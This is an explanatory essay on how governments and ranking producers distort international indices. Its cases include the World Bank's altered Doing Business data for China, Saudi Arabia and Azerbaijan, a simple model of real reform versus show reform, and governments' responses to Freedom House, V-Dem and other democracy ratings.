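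Bisbee, Hollyer and colleagues (2019), in *The Millennium Development Goals and Education*, looked for the same thing in whole countries. The goals, which followed a United Nations summit in 2000, included every child completing primary school by 2015, but there was no such target for secondary school. Bisbee and colleagues expected governments to move money and staff from secondary to primary education, especially governments that did not have to answer to voters or publish much information.

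Across the 114 countries studied from 1980 to 2010, primary enrolment grew faster after 2000 than before, and the gap between primary and secondary enrolment widened. Both changes were generally smaller in countries with more accountable governments, although whether democracy or transparency made the difference depended on the statistical method. There was no sign that foreign aid explained the effect.

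None of this means that fewer children went to secondary school. When Bisbee and colleagues analysed secondary and higher enrolment separately, they found no clear change after 2000 once they accounted for aid. The gap could have widened only because primary enrolment grew faster. The goals also applied to every country at once, so there was no comparison group, and Bisbee and colleagues make no causal claim. Brookings (2016) credits the rise in primary enrolment partly to the goals and partly to governments that abolished school fees. The study by Bisbee and colleagues is therefore reasonable evidence that priorities shifted towards primary school, which the goals measured, but weak evidence that secondary school suffered.

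A government could come close to the target for primary school enrolment by filling classrooms, whether or not the children learned anything. Brookings describes a learning crisis in which many children spent years in school without learning to read or write.

### How strong pressure can crowd out reform

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained this kind of displacement in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). In their model, a worker has several tasks, and the employer can measure some of them better than others. If the employer pays a large bonus for the tasks that are easy to measure, the worker spends less time on the rest. A teacher whose pay depends on test scores, for instance, may stop teaching anything that isn't on the test. If the other tasks matter enough, the employer may do better to pay a flat wage.

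In the case of a ranking, the government is the worker and a better score is the bonus. Suppose a government chooses an amount of real reform, *r*, and an amount of show reform, *s*, neither of which can be negative. Both raise the score equally, so the score is *r* + *s*. The government gains *B* for each point of the score, where *B* stands for the pressure from voters, investors and donors. It also gains 2 for each point of real reform, because real reform helps the country. Its payoff is:

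payoff = B(r + s) + 2r − (2r² + 0.5s² + 1.5rs)

The part in brackets is the effort that reform takes. Real reform takes more effort than show reform, and each extra point of either takes more than the last. The term 1.5*rs* means that each kind of reform makes the other harder, as it would if both needed the same officials and the same hours in parliament.

The government adds real reform until the next small amount costs as much as it brings in, so that 4*r* + 1.5*s* = *B* + 2. If it does any show reform, it adds that until *s* + 1.5*r* = *B*. Solving these equations for different levels of pressure gives:

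| Pressure (B) | Real reform (r) | Show reform (s) | Score (r + s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1.2 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 1.14 | 1.71 |
| 2.25 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.29 | 2.57 | 2.86 |
| 4 | 0 | 4.00 | 4.00 |

Moderate pressure, up to *B* = 1.2, leads the government to do more real reform and no show reform, because show reform isn't yet worth the trouble it would cause. Beyond that, show reform starts to crowd out real reform. At 2.25, the government does exactly as much real reform as it would with no ranking, but its score is four times as high. By 4, it does no real reform. The score keeps rising with pressure throughout, so someone who saw only the score would think that more pressure always worked better.

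The numbers are invented, but the example shows which assumptions matter. Without the term 1.5*rs*, show reform would still inflate the score, but real reform would keep rising with pressure and reach 1.25 at *B* = 3. So whether gaming displaces reform depends on whether the two compete for the same people, money and political goodwill. Sometimes they may help each other, as when agencies that governments set up to improve their Doing Business rank went on to work on wider reforms.

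A ranking can also withstand much more pressure before governments start to game it if its producer has better indicators for telling show reform from real reform. If show reform earned only half a point, the government in the example would do no show reform until *B* reached 6, and by then it would be doing 2 points of real reform.

### When a partial reform is still worth having

ISET's post accepts most of the criticism of Doing Business but still defends the older, simpler version of the index. Azerbaijan's government envied Georgia's success and made large gains in the ranking. In ISET's account, the country remained corrupt and dominated by clans, but its firms and citizens were better off with fewer and more efficient rules. ISET adds that governments responded because the index covered things they could change quickly. Few politicians will work to raise their country's rank in an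 index of infrastructure and skills if the result comes long after the next election.

Hans Gutbrod, who replied to ESI's criticism in ESI's *Debating Doing Business*, wrote that he had invested in Georgia only because of its reforms along the lines Doing Business suggested. Bisbee and colleagues also concede a benefit in schools, since having more children in primary school means more can go on to secondary school. Without outside pressure, a government might have spent the money on a small elite.

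The worked example supports this defence up to a point. At *B* = 2, show reform makes up two-thirds of the score, yet the government does more real reform than it would without a ranking. A lot of gaming is therefore compatible with a ranking that does some good. What would count against the ranking is evidence that the country ended up with less real reform than it would otherwise have had, and a score can't provide that. Other evidence can help to separate the cases:

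| Question | If the improvement is real | If it is gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Do officials apply the new law? | Firms report shorter waits, including firms without connections | Firms report the same waits or longer ones |
| Does the reform go beyond the sample? | Other cities and related procedures improve as well | Only the measured city or procedure improves |
| Are the figures true? | Satellite images, trading partners' records or independent surveys agree with them | They exceed independent figures, most of all when the government badly needs a good result |
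| Has effort moved? | Unmeasured services develop much as before | Unmeasured services get worse or fall behind their earlier trend |

One sign is rarely enough to show that a government has gamed its score. Secondary schools might fall behind because of a recession, and firms might report longer waits because a building boom has brought in more permit applications. Comparing the country with similar unranked countries would help to rule out such causes, but few exist because producers usually try to rank every country. Researchers also need figures from before the ranking began, or at least from before the reform. Hallward-Driemeier and Pritchett could follow changes over time only in countries where the World Bank had surveyed firms more than once.

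## How the World Bank's Doing Business rankings were altered

A country can also rise in a ranking because the ranking's producer changes the country's data. World Bank staff raised China's score in the 2018 edition of Doing Business, and in the 2020 edition they raised Saudi Arabia's and lowered Azerbaijan's. Much of the evidence comes from Machen and colleagues, lawyers at the American firm WilmerHale, whom the Bank hired in January 2021 to find out how this had happened. They collected about five million documents, reviewed 80,000 of them and interviewed more than three dozen current and former employees. Some evidence may be missing, because the Bank wiped an employee's phone when the employee left or got a new one.

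### China in the 2018 edition

The Bank prepared the 2018 edition during 2017, while it was asking its member governments for more capital. The new money would change each government's share of the Bank, and China was among the countries worried about how the Bank would recalculate those shares. Jim Yong Kim, the Bank's president, and Kristalina Georgieva, its chief executive and second in command, led the campaign for capital. Georgieva later told the lawyers that the Bank would have been in "very deep trouble" if the campaign had missed its goals.

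From May 2017, senior Chinese officials complained to Kim and others that China's rank in the previous edition, 78th, didn't reflect its reforms. Kim told them that the method might need updating, but also that China could rise by making reforms the existing method counted. He said he gave the same answer to every government that complained. The Chinese officials pressed harder as publication approached. In September, China's representative on the Bank's board told staff that everyone would be relieved if the rank improved. On 14 October, a senior official had dinner with Georgieva and told her she was the person responsible for making sure the report recognised China's reforms.

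By then the draft ranked China 85th. China's score had risen, but countries ranked close to it had improved more. Kim's staff heard this from the senior director of the department that produced the ranking, whom the Center for Global Development's *The Data Manipulation Scandal That Could Topple the Heads* identifies as Shanta Devarajan. On 16 October, one of the ranking's managers approved the report with China still 85th and authorised sending it to the printer.

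The next day, Kim's aides met Devarajan and the managers of Doing Business and asked how China could rank higher. According to one manager, the department replied that the data was accurate and that the Bank should publish it. The aides still wanted to know where China would rank if its data included Hong Kong, which Doing Business treated as a separate economy and ranked 5th. They were told that China would rank 70th. One aide then asked about also adding Macao, but the Bank had no data on it.

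Georgieva took over on 18 October. For political reasons, she ruled out adding Hong Kong. One of the managers suggested using only the higher of Beijing's and Shanghai's scores, instead of the usual weighted average of the two. Devarajan reported a day later that this wouldn't work, because the same rule would also raise the scores of China's competitors. Paul Romer, in *Recent Timeline for the Doing Business Scandal*, suggests that the staff may have known this all along and proposed the idea as passive resistance. Devarajan recommended publishing the original figures with a long explanation of China's progress.

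It was easier to move China past its neighbours by changing its own data than by adding a rule that would apply to every country. According to Devarajan and the ranking's managers, Georgieva asked her adviser Simeon Djankov, a founder of Doing Business, to see the report through to publication. A small group of managers then looked for data points that were reasonably open to question and that they could change with the least damage to the rest of the report. One concerned a Chinese law on secured loans. The team had at first withheld some of the points available for this law, but experts disagreed about its effect, so the managers could defend giving China more credit. No other country had such a law, so the change wouldn't affect any other country's score.

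The group changed three data points, one each for starting a business, credit and taxes. The changes together added nearly a point to China's score and returned it to 78th place, its rank the year before. When a manager sent Djankov the changes, he replied, "Excellent work. Please go ahead with report publication."

Devarajan told Georgieva the following day that he could "live with" the result. He told the lawyers that she thanked him for doing his "bit for multilateralism", which he understood to mean helping to avoid angering China during the talks about capital. On the last weekend of October, Georgieva went to a manager's home to collect a printed copy of the report and thanked the manager for helping to resolve the problem. She had never visited the manager at home before, and she told the lawyers she couldn't recall why she had thought it necessary. The Bank published the report on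 31 October 2017.

### Chile, India and an audit that missed China

These changes were not yet public in January 2018, when Romer, then the Bank's chief economist, told the *Wall Street Journal* that he had lost faith in the ranking. He cited Chile, which had fallen from 34th in 2014, when the socialist Michelle Bachelet became president, to 57th in 2017, according to BusinessLIVE (2018). Romer apologised to Chile and said that business conditions there had not worsened under Bachelet by the Bank's earlier measures. He also suggested that Bank staff's political motives had tainted the results. Bachelet demanded an investigation. Augusto Lopez-Claros, the Chilean economist who had run Doing Business, told Quartz the claim that the new methods targeted Chile was "wholly without merit".

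Less than three months after she had, by the lawyers' account, overseen the changes to China's rank, Georgieva wrote to Chile's finance minister that the Bank's management did not share Romer's view. Romer retracted his accusation the day after her letter. In a statement, the World Bank (2018) quoted him as writing that he had "not seen any sign of manipulation" in Doing Business or any other Bank report. He resigned eight days later.

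Romer had retracted his claim about motives, but Chile's rank had still moved a great deal while its laws changed little. Sandefur and Wadhwa, in *Why the World Bank Should Ditch the "Doing Business" Rankings*, thought a conspiracy unlikely, but objected that the Bank chose its methods while it could see how they affected each country. If an innocent change had put Chile first, they argued, the Bank would surely have reviewed its method, yet it accepted a change that pushed Chile down. Staff can bias a ranking this way without meaning to, if they double-check only the results that surprise them.

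India's climb from 130th to 100th place in the 2018 edition led to a similar dispute. Critics objected that Sandefur and Wadhwa's fixed-method recalculation left out useful additions to the index, so the two tried a second approach at the Center for Global Development, which kept the new indicators but joined the old and new series together. In 2014, for example, the Bank had changed its method for the credit area and published that year's score under both methods. India scored 81.25 under the old method and 65 under the new one. Sandefur and Wadhwa divided the first figure by the second and multiplied India's later credit scores by the result:

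81.25 / 65 = 1.25

For instance, a later score of 70 would become 87.5. This adjustment keeps the change of method from looking like a fall in India's performance, but still shows any later change in its score. With similar adjustments in every area, India's 30-place jump shrank to a modest rise.

The adjustment is rough. It assumes that each point under the new method is worth 1.25 points under the old one, so any later credit score above 80 would be adjusted to more than 100. It also uses a different multiplier for each country, which makes the adjusted scores harder to compare. But the earlier recalculation, which didn't have these problems, shrank India's rise in much the same way, so the finding doesn't depend on the adjustment.

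Devarajan defended the Bank in *Wrong criticisms of Doing Business*. He wrote that an outside panel had asked for broader indicators in 2013, that the Bank had consulted widely before adding them, and that new indicators were bound to change some countries' scores. He compared the ranking to a race, where Usain Bolt is placed against the other runners and not a hypothetical field. He also pointed out that India had carried out eight reforms in a year, which only two other countries had matched. He wrote that some countries that reformed saw no change in rank because others in their "ranking neighborhood" had done even more. He had given Kim's staff the same explanation, in almost the same words, for China's fall to 85th.

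In a rejoinder from the Center for Global Development, Sandefur accepted that ranks are relative, that the new indicators were meant as improvements and that India had reformed. He still objected to comparing ranks from different years, which the Bank had encouraged with a press release announcing that India "jumps" in the rankings. He also found that the Bank had compared India's new rank with an outdated one. It had published a score of 55.27 for India in the 2017 edition but later revised it to 56.05. On the revised data, India would have ranked 123rd that year instead of 130th, so its rise on the Bank's own figures was 23 places rather than 30. Devarajan was right that India had earned some of its rise, but the Bank's headline exaggerated it.

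The Bank asked two financial economists to audit the data. In *On the Integrity of the "Ease of Doing Business" Indicators*, Morck and Shou (2018) traced the figures for Chile and twelve other economies from the survey answers to the published scores, and found no manipulation. They judged that each major change of method had a sound economic reason, but that the method changed so frequently that scores often moved even when nothing in the country had changed. Politicians could then blame the method for a bad rank even if they had neglected their institutions, and couldn't use a better rank to prove that they had carried out real reforms.

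The audit covered only the 2015, 2016 and 2017 editions, so it couldn't have found the changes to China's data in the 2018 edition. In July 2018 the World Bank (2018) announced that the audit "clearly shows" that Lopez-Claros and all other Doing Business staff had acted with integrity. The audit may well have been right about Chile, but the Bank was using it to vouch for a team that had altered China's data nine months earlier.

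### Saudi Arabia, Jordan and Azerbaijan in the 2020 edition

Saudi officials complained to Kim in September 2018 that Doing Business had failed to recognise many of their reforms. Saudi Arabia also paid the Bank for advice on economic policy, including some of the areas that Doing Business measured. In January 2019, Djankov said in a speech in Saudi Arabia that this advice would bring the country significant gains in the ranking.

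Each edition also listed the economies that had improved most. In August 2019, the draft of the 2020 list had Jordan first and Saudi Arabia second. In September, Djankov, who by then ran the department that produced the ranking, told the team to find a way to move Jordan down. According to one manager, Djankov's reason was that Jordan was under economic and social strain and the report wouldn't be credible with Jordan as the top reformer. A team member went to Jordan to check its reforms and found the data was correct. The team then looked for ways to raise Saudi Arabia instead.

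On 30 September, the team raised Saudi Arabia's score on the legal rights index from 3 to 4 and reduced the time that firms supposedly needed to comply with a new value added tax. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) had a similar tax, so the team had to reduce the UAE's compliance time too, which raised the UAE's score slightly but left its rank unchanged. Saudi Arabia finished ahead of Jordan.

It is less clear who wanted this than in China's case. Djankov said the idea came from two senior officials in the Bank's Middle East department, one of whom had been Kim's chief of staff in 2017, but both denied it. Machen and colleagues think a senior staff member probably wanted to reward Saudi Arabia for its importance to the Bank. They also say first place would have confirmed Djankov's prediction and made the advice look worth its price, but they infer these motives from the circumstances.

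The lawyers found no evidence that the president's office took part in the Saudi changes. David Malpass, an appointee of Donald Trump, had succeeded Kim as president in 2019. The Center for Global Development objects that the lawyers spent less than a page on the Saudi case and never mentioned Malpass, so readers can't tell how thoroughly they investigated his role. It also cites a Bloomberg report that Malpass had considered changing the method in ways that would have lowered China's rank.

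Azerbaijan lost points because Djankov didn't trust its government. He suspected officials of influencing the private-sector experts who answered the Bank's questionnaires, and in August 2019 he told the team to examine the country's data. The team confirmed most of the reforms, but Djankov overruled it. According to several team members, he had reforms in electricity, contract enforcement and foreign trade left out of the final report. Several employees thought he had a personal dislike of the country.

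Djankov also changed how the Bank scored the protection of minority investors. The team normally consulted governments about a new method and introduced it in a later edition. After learning that this one would lower Azerbaijan's score, Djankov brought it forward and put it into effect within weeks. It also lowered many other countries' scores. The Bank's managers later called the new method technically sound but said it had come too late in the process and without enough consultation.

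In December 2020, the Bank published a review with corrected figures for all four countries. ANI's *China's position in World Bank doing business report slumps by 7 places* (2020) quotes them:

| Country | Edition | Published score | Published rank | Corrected score | Corrected rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 2018 | 65.3 | 78 | 64.5 | 85 |
| Saudi Arabia | 2020 | 71.6 | 62 | 70.9 | 63 |
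| UAE | 2020 | 80.9 | 16 | 80.8 | 16 |
| Azerbaijan | 2020 | 76.7 | 34 | 78.5 | 28 |

Saudi Arabia gained almost as many points as China but rose only one place. However, it also ranked first among the improvers, and Bloomberg's *World Bank Corrects Country Rankings After Probe of Altered Data* (2020) reports that it would not have done so on the corrected data. Azerbaijan would have been among the top ten improvers on that data. Publishing several lists from the same data gives people several reasons to alter it, because a change that hardly affects one list can make a large difference in another.

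### Why the staff went along

The Bank's auditors interviewed 15 members of the Doing Business team in 2020. Nine said they had come under direct or indirect pressure to manipulate data, and eight of them said they had done so, according to the World Bank's *Data Integrity in the Production Process of the Doing Business Report* (2020). The same eight reported the problem to the department's new managers in June 2020, two months after Djankov left the Bank.

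Staff told Machen and colleagues why they had waited. In 2017, they believed the instructions came from the top of the Bank and that refusing would risk their jobs. In 2019, Djankov warned them at a meeting that he had connections in the Bank's ethics office and would find out if anyone complained about him. Nearly everyone who had worked for him described him as a bully, and several employees said they had lost promotions or responsibilities for standing up to him. People on short-term contracts were the most afraid, because some might have had to leave the United States if the Bank didn't renew their contracts.

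The team also had few written rules, so someone who wanted to report Djankov would have had trouble saying which one he had broken. Djankov defended his treatment of Azerbaijan with what he called the "Uzbekistan Protocol", an unwritten rule that let the Bank hold back credit for suspicious reforms. Some of his colleagues had never heard of it. One manager remembered that the team had once frozen Uzbekistan's data, but said this was decided jointly with several officials responsible for the country, not on one person's orders. Employees also said that the late change to the scoring of investor protection broke the Bank's policy, but nobody could produce a written version.

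The team also kept poor records of late changes. It circulated a draft throughout the Bank before publication and could still change the data after that. It made 112 such changes to the 2018, 2019 and 2020 editions, and the auditors found no documented approval by the department's management for any of them. Nine of the changes also lacked an adequate record of the reason. Staff later reported these same nine as irregular: three each for China and Azerbaijan, two for Saudi Arabia and one for the UAE. A search for late changes without a proper explanation would therefore have found all nine. But eleven people, including analysts and technical staff, could unlock a country's data after review, and the system did not alert managers or keep a record when they did.

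Most of the employees the lawyers interviewed also brought up the Bank's paid advice to governments. The Bank sold help with the same business rules it graded, and a higher rank was a convenient way to show clients that the advice worked. Members of the Doing Business team said that colleagues who advised governments had lobbied them to give those governments credit for reforms. Some of the team had also given such advice themselves for a time. After the 2018 edition, the Bank's leaders arranged advisory projects with China to improve the country's results.

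Machen and colleagues warn that the contracts could look like a scheme in which governments paid for a better rank, but they don't report that any government bought one. China's projects came after its data was changed, so they can't have been the reason for the changes. Saudi Arabia's contracts are only a possible motive. The conflict of interest would have been serious even if nobody had altered the data, because a government that paid for advice and then rose in the ranking couldn't show that it had earned its place.

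The lawyers write that readers should not infer any improper behaviour by Chinese or other officials, who often had a legitimate interest in their countries' ranks. As far as the evidence shows, Chinese officials complained and reminded the Bank's leaders how much the ranking mattered to them, but the Bank's own managers were responsible for altering it. If a ranking's producer depends on a government for money, that government may therefore not need to ask for anything improper, because the producer's leaders can guess what would please it.

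### The denials and the IMF's decision

By the time the lawyers' report came out in September 2021, Georgieva was head of the International Monetary Fund (IMF). In a statement published by the IMF (2021), she said that she disagreed "fundamentally" with the findings about her role. Bloomberg's *Georgieva Gives IMF Board Detailed Defense on World Bank Probe* (2021) describes her more detailed response in a letter to the IMF board's ethics committee. She wrote that she had asked the team to check every data point thoroughly and to address complaints from many governments that their reforms hadn't improved their ranks. She said she learned only later that the team had decided to change some of China's data, and she denied that she had asked Djankov to get involved.

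Kim confirmed that he had asked his staff where China would rank. He said they might have misread his wish to be informed as an instruction to improve China's rank, but he also thought it unlikely that they had acted on their own. One of his top aides said he would not have discussed changing the method unless Kim or the chief of staff had directed him to. The lawyers found no proof that Kim directly ordered anyone to make illegitimate changes.

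Djankov said he played no part in revising the 2018 edition, was in London for most of the period and didn't remember the email in which he approved the changes. According to the Bank's door records, he was in its Washington offices shortly before publication. He defended his decisions on Azerbaijan and said the new scoring of investor protection made the report more accurate, but conceded that he may have been wrong to introduce it without telling governments first.

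Devarajan's reply was the most damaging to the lawyers' account, because they had relied on him as a witness. As Rappler reported, he wrote that he had never felt pressure to change China's scores. He said the lawyers had included Georgieva's instruction to make sure that China got credit for its reforms but left out the rest of it, "without compromising the integrity of Doing Business". He described the changes as corrections of coding errors or judgement calls. Joseph Stiglitz, a former chief economist of the Bank, called the report "a hatchet job" and said that Doing Business staff had told him they felt no pressure from Georgieva.

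The Center for Global Development separates two claims in these denials. One is that nobody manipulated anything and the changes were honest judgements. The evidence against this is strong. The Bank's own review in 2020 found that neither the ranking's method nor any new information justified the changes, and the auditors separately recorded staff saying that they had manipulated data. The timing is further evidence, since the managers changed China's data only after approving the report and trying other ways to raise the country's rank.

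The other claim is that staff manipulated the data without an order from Georgieva. This is harder to rule out, because the lawyers never say that she told anyone to falsify a number. They say that she took charge of the problem after the report was finished, considered and rejected other ways of raising China's rank, and thanked people once it had risen. Georgieva describes a general check on many countries' complaints. Her account fits poorly with this sequence, and the Bank's review found irregular changes in that edition only for China. But the evidence of her intent depends largely on other people's memories of conversations, and one of the main witnesses disputes how the lawyers used his recollections.

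The IMF's board met eight times about the matter and announced its decision on 11 October 2021. It said that the information it had seen "did not conclusively demonstrate" that Georgieva had played an improper role, and it reaffirmed its full confidence in her (Taktakishvili, 2021, *Statement By The IMF On Its Review On The Investigation*). It did not say that the changes to China's data were legitimate, or that the lawyers were wrong about them. On the same day, Janet Yellen, the American treasury secretary, told Georgieva that the report raised "legitimate issues and concerns" (U.S. Treasury, 2021, *Secretary of the Treasury Janet L. Yellen’s Call with IMF Managing Director*). The IMF (2022) later issued a statement on a review of its own safeguards for data and analysis.

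### The end of the ranking

The Bank paused Doing Business in August 2020, and in December the World Bank (2020) said it would publish the next edition in the coming months with corrected data. After further reviews, it decided to end the series, although the lawyers had recommended ways to protect it from further interference. The World Bank (2021) announced the decision on 16 September 2021, the day it released the lawyers' report, and said it would work on a new approach, which became a successor report called Business Ready.

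Governments that had set a target for their rank could no longer reach it once the rankings ended. India came 63rd in the last edition, short of the top-50 place that Modi had promised. The Bank also lost an index that it had used as a condition or a measure of success in $15 billion of loans, by the Center for Global Development's count.

The closure didn't repeal the reforms, and rules can stay in force without a ranking. China's cabinet, for example, had issued a decree on improving the business environment, and Beijing had set up several levels of coordination to carry out its reforms, according to a World Bank study. It is less clear how many of the more than 50 reform committees kept working, or whether governments kept cutting delays after the ranking ended. Agencies that had already moved on to reforms outside Doing Business probably had the best chance of lasting, because their work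 no longer depended on a rank.

Some governments had reason to want the series back. In November 2021, Azernews' *WB may restore publishing Doing Business reports* (2021) reported a Bank vice-president's remark that publication might resume, and noted that the Bank had understated Azerbaijan's results and left out some of its reforms.

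## How governments attack Freedom House and other raters of democracy

The World Bank altered China's data while it was asking its member governments, including China, for more capital. Organisations that rate democracy rarely need money from the governments they criticise, so those governments have less influence inside them and tend to attack from outside. The mildest attack is a public rebuttal, but a government can also complain through its diplomats, sponsor a rival index, cut off a rater's funding, sanction the rater's leaders or ban people from working with it. Governments usually justify the harsher measures on grounds that have little to do with ratings, so it is hard to tell how much a bad score contributed.

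### India's fall to Partly Free

India lost its Free status in Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2021*, when its score fell from 71 to 67. Freedom House cited several years of rising violence and discriminatory policies against Muslims, and a crackdown on critics in the media, universities and campaign groups. India kept full marks on the questions about its national elections and the opposition's chance of winning them. All four lost points came from civil liberties, and they were enough to change India's status because it was already near the boundary.

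India's information ministry called the report "misleading, incorrect and misplaced" and answered it point by point, according to ThePrint's *'Misleading, incorrect' — govt issues point-by-point rebuttal to 'partly free' tag for India*. Its replies on three of the lost points were:

| Subject | Change in score | Freedom House's reason | Ministry's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free speech in private and public | 4 to 3 | Frequent use of sedition and other charges to deter criticism | State governments are mainly responsible for policing |
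| Non-governmental organisations | 3 to 2 | Tighter rules on foreign funding, and a freeze on Amnesty International's assets | Amnesty had permission to receive foreign money only once, 20 years earlier, and later got round the rules |
| Independent courts | 3 to 2 | Reasons including a retired chief justice's appointment to parliament | None in press accounts |

In its first two replies, the ministry didn't deny the events. On free speech, it held someone else responsible, and on Amnesty, it argued that the law justified what officials had done. It also pointed out that other parties governed many of India's states after free and fair elections. That didn't answer the downgrade, because Freedom House had already given India full marks for its elections, but it may have sounded convincing to people who hadn't read the report.

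In a shorter reply, the foreign ministry's spokesman, Anurag Srivastava, said Freedom House's political judgements were "as inaccurate and distorted as their maps", according to The Wire's *'Misleading, Incorrect, Misplaced': Centre Reacts to India's Downgrading in Think Tank Report*. He was probably referring to a map that Freedom House had tweeted with the report, which left out Jammu and Kashmir and Ladakh. Freedom House assesses Indian Kashmir separately from the rest of India. The finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, also said that the group should get India's map right first. Complaining about the map, which most Indians would understand at once, let ministers avoid discussing sedition charges.

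Days after the downgrade, the external affairs minister, S. Jaishankar, called such organisations "self-appointed custodians of the world". openDemocracy's *Inside India's battle to control the democracy narrative*, which draws on internal government documents, reports that officials took the ratings much more seriously in private. About nine months earlier, Sanjeev Sanyal, an adviser in the finance ministry, had prepared a 36-page presentation on how subjective ratings affected India's credit rating. Democracy ratings feed into the Worldwide Governance Indicators, a World Bank dataset that credit-rating agencies use when judging how risky it is to lend to a country. Sanyal warned that a fall in these indicators could raise India's borrowing costs.

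Some officials agreed with the criticism. The Reporters' Collective, a group of Indian investigative journalists, obtained notes that the law ministry had prepared on two other rankings, the Democracy Index and the Rule of Law Index. One note concluded that India's investigating agencies "have become politicised". Another said that lawbreakers were becoming lawmakers. The files don't show who wrote the notes, and they don't concern Freedom House's report, but they suggest that the government didn't see such ratings as only foreign prejudice.

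The Indian government also kept questions about its ranking out of parliament. In July 2021, officials persuaded the upper house's secretariat to disallow a question about India's place in the Democracy Index. In February 2022, they blocked another by citing a rule against questions about bodies that aren't responsible to the government. Opposition politicians could still cite the ranking in public, but they couldn't make a minister explain it in parliament.

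Freedom House did not restore India's lost points. It lowered the country's political rights score from 34 to 33 in 2023, according to *Despite Govt Claims, Why India Not Even 'Partly Free'* (Patel, 2026). In that newspaper column, published five years after the earlier downgrade, Patel was still arguing with the government about it.

### Rebuttals from Hong Kong and Washington

A government can dispute a report and advertise its rank at the same time. In 2023, Hong Kong fell from first to second place in Economic Freedom of the World, a yearly ranking by the Fraser Institute, a Canadian think tank. Hong Kong Free Press (2023) reported that it was the first time the city had lost the top spot. In a press release titled *Hong Kong continues to rank among top of world's freest economies* (2023), the government boasted of the city's first place for freedom to trade, then called the institute's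 claims about new barriers to business "factually wrong" and its account of military interference in the rule of law "completely fictitious".

By the 2025 report, Hong Kong was back in first place. The Hong Kong government's *Hong Kong once again ranks as the world's freest economy* (2025) welcomed the result as confirmation of the city's strengths, but asked the institute to reflect the facts more accurately in future. The institute evidently hadn't dropped its criticism, since the 2025 report still contained remarks that the government disliked about the national security laws. There is no sign that the government's complaints in 2023 contributed to the better rank.

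American officials have reacted similarly to bad ratings of their own country. V-Dem, a research institute at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, compiles its data with contributions from more than 4,000 scholars. In March 2026, it lowered the United States from 20th to 51st of 179 countries. Its *Democracy Report 2026* (2026) no longer classed the United States as a liberal democracy, a status the country had held for over 50 years. The institute's founding director, Staffan Lindberg, cited the concentration of power in the presidency, the administration's disregard for laws and Congress, and its attacks on the media and free speech.

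White House spokeswoman Olivia Wales called this "a ridiculous claim made by an irrelevant, blatantly biased organization", according to Connecticut Public's *Trump is dismantling democracy at 'unprecedented' speed, global report finds* (2026). She also called Trump the most transparent and accessible president ever. In the quoted remarks, she didn't dispute any particular finding. Such a reply takes a government almost no effort and, unlike India's long rebuttal, gives journalists no list of complaints to check.

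### Complaints through diplomats

In April 2026, China formally protested to the United States about the State Department's report on Hong Kong (Zhao, 2026, *China lodges protest over US report on Hong Kong*). A government can't protest to a private organisation in quite the same way, but a private rating may still become part of a dispute between states. In 2024, a State Department report on religious freedom cited Freedom House's decision to lower one of Hong Kong's scores from 4 to 3, and Hong Kong officials then denounced the State Department's report as slander (Lo, *Hong Kong government denounces 'slander' in US report downgrading city's religious freedom*).

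India sent its diplomats directly to the organisations that produce global rankings. In early 2020, a year before the Freedom House downgrade, its most senior civil servant ordered ministries to track the country's place in about 30 global indices. This became a programme called Global Indices for Reforms and Growth. NITI Aayog, the government think tank that coordinates the programme, says on its page *Global Indices for Reforms and Growth* that the purpose is to use the indices to drive reform. The Reporters' Collective found that officials also used the programme to lobby. Officials assigned every indicator to a ministry and asked where the producer got its data, whether the government had its own figures, and whether a different indicator could replace one on which India did badly.

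One of the indices was the Democracy Index, which the Economist Intelligence Unit compiles from 60 questions. India's High Commission in London spent months trying to get a meeting with Fung Siu, the unit's principal economist for Asia. When Siu joined a video call, she explained the method but declined the High Commission's offer of data and research. She said the unit never consulted governments about its ratings and only sent them the finished report.

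The World Bank, by contrast, talked to many governments while it prepared Doing Business. The Economist Intelligence Unit's policy makes lobbying much harder, but it also prevents a government with a valid correction from offering it before publication.

India had a more specific complaint about the Global Hunger Index, which a German and an Irish charity publish. The 2019 index ranked India 102nd of 117 countries, and a senior official wrote to the charities that newer Indian surveys would have put the country 91st. The charities replied that they had used the latest data available by July 2019 for every country. One of the surveys India wanted them to use had come out only in October, so they promised to consider it for the next edition. Their answer was reasonable. India's complaint may have been too, although its own officials had noted that the consistency of that survey was unclear.

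The government also wanted the index to give less weight to children. Three of the four indicators covered children under five, who made up only 11.5% of India's population, and India scored badly on those three. The charities refused, saying that malnutrition in early childhood does lasting damage. In July 2024 India again asked them to accept other sources of data, and they declined. India ranked 94th in 2020, 111th in 2023 and 105th in 2024.

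Vision IAS's *Government monitors 26 global indices under GIRG framework* (2025) reports that the government's monitoring list had shrunk to 26 indices by December 2025 but still included the Democracy Index. Lokmat Times quotes a minister as saying that 17 ministries were responsible for the indices and had to press the publishers to use the most recent official data. Newer official figures may well make an index more accurate, but they also give a government more control over its score, especially on subjects such as hunger or crime, where it collects the figures itself.

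### Rival indices

Surya Prakash, a former head of India's state broadcaster, wrote to Prime Minister Narendra Modi in November 2020 that India should "define democracy and judge other nations" instead of accepting their judgement. Modi's office passed the idea to the foreign ministry. By March 2021, officials were preparing a presentation on the strength of Indian democracy. It cited the *Ramayana*, an ancient epic, as evidence of early self-government, and described how officials had set up a polling station in a national park for a single voter.

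According to openDemocracy, the Indian government asked the Observer Research Foundation, a think tank that works closely with it, in early 2023 to develop a democracy index. Dawn's *India plans its own democracy index, after global rankings downgrade* relays a similar report by Al Jazeera. But the evidence comes mostly from unnamed officials. NITI Aayog told Al Jazeera that it wasn't developing such an index itself, but didn't say whether it was helping anyone else develop one. The Reporters' Collective investigated the plan in late 2024 and couldn't independently confirm it. The foundation had published no index by then.

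An Indian index of a different kind, the Responsible Nations Index, did appear in January 2026. The World Intellectual Foundation launched it with three partners, including Jawaharlal Nehru University in Delhi and a management institute in Mumbai, according to News On AIR's *World Intellectual Foundation to launch Responsible Nations Index on Jan 19* (2026). One part of the index covers a country's duties to its own citizens, including dignity, justice and well-being, and another covers the environment. Business Today's *Ahead of the US, China, Japan, India ranks 16th* (2026) reported that India ranked 16th of 154 countries. Singapore ranked first, the United States 66th and China 68th, according to *India 16, US 66, China 68* (2026).

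It is debatable whether this counts as a rival index. The university and the management institute are public bodies, and the foundation's chairman, Jagdish Mukhi, is a veteran politician from Modi's party. A former president of India was due to attend the launch. However, these links do not prove that the government ordered the index or influenced India's place in it. The index also measures responsibility rather than democracy, so a country could do well on it and badly in Freedom in the World without either being wrong.

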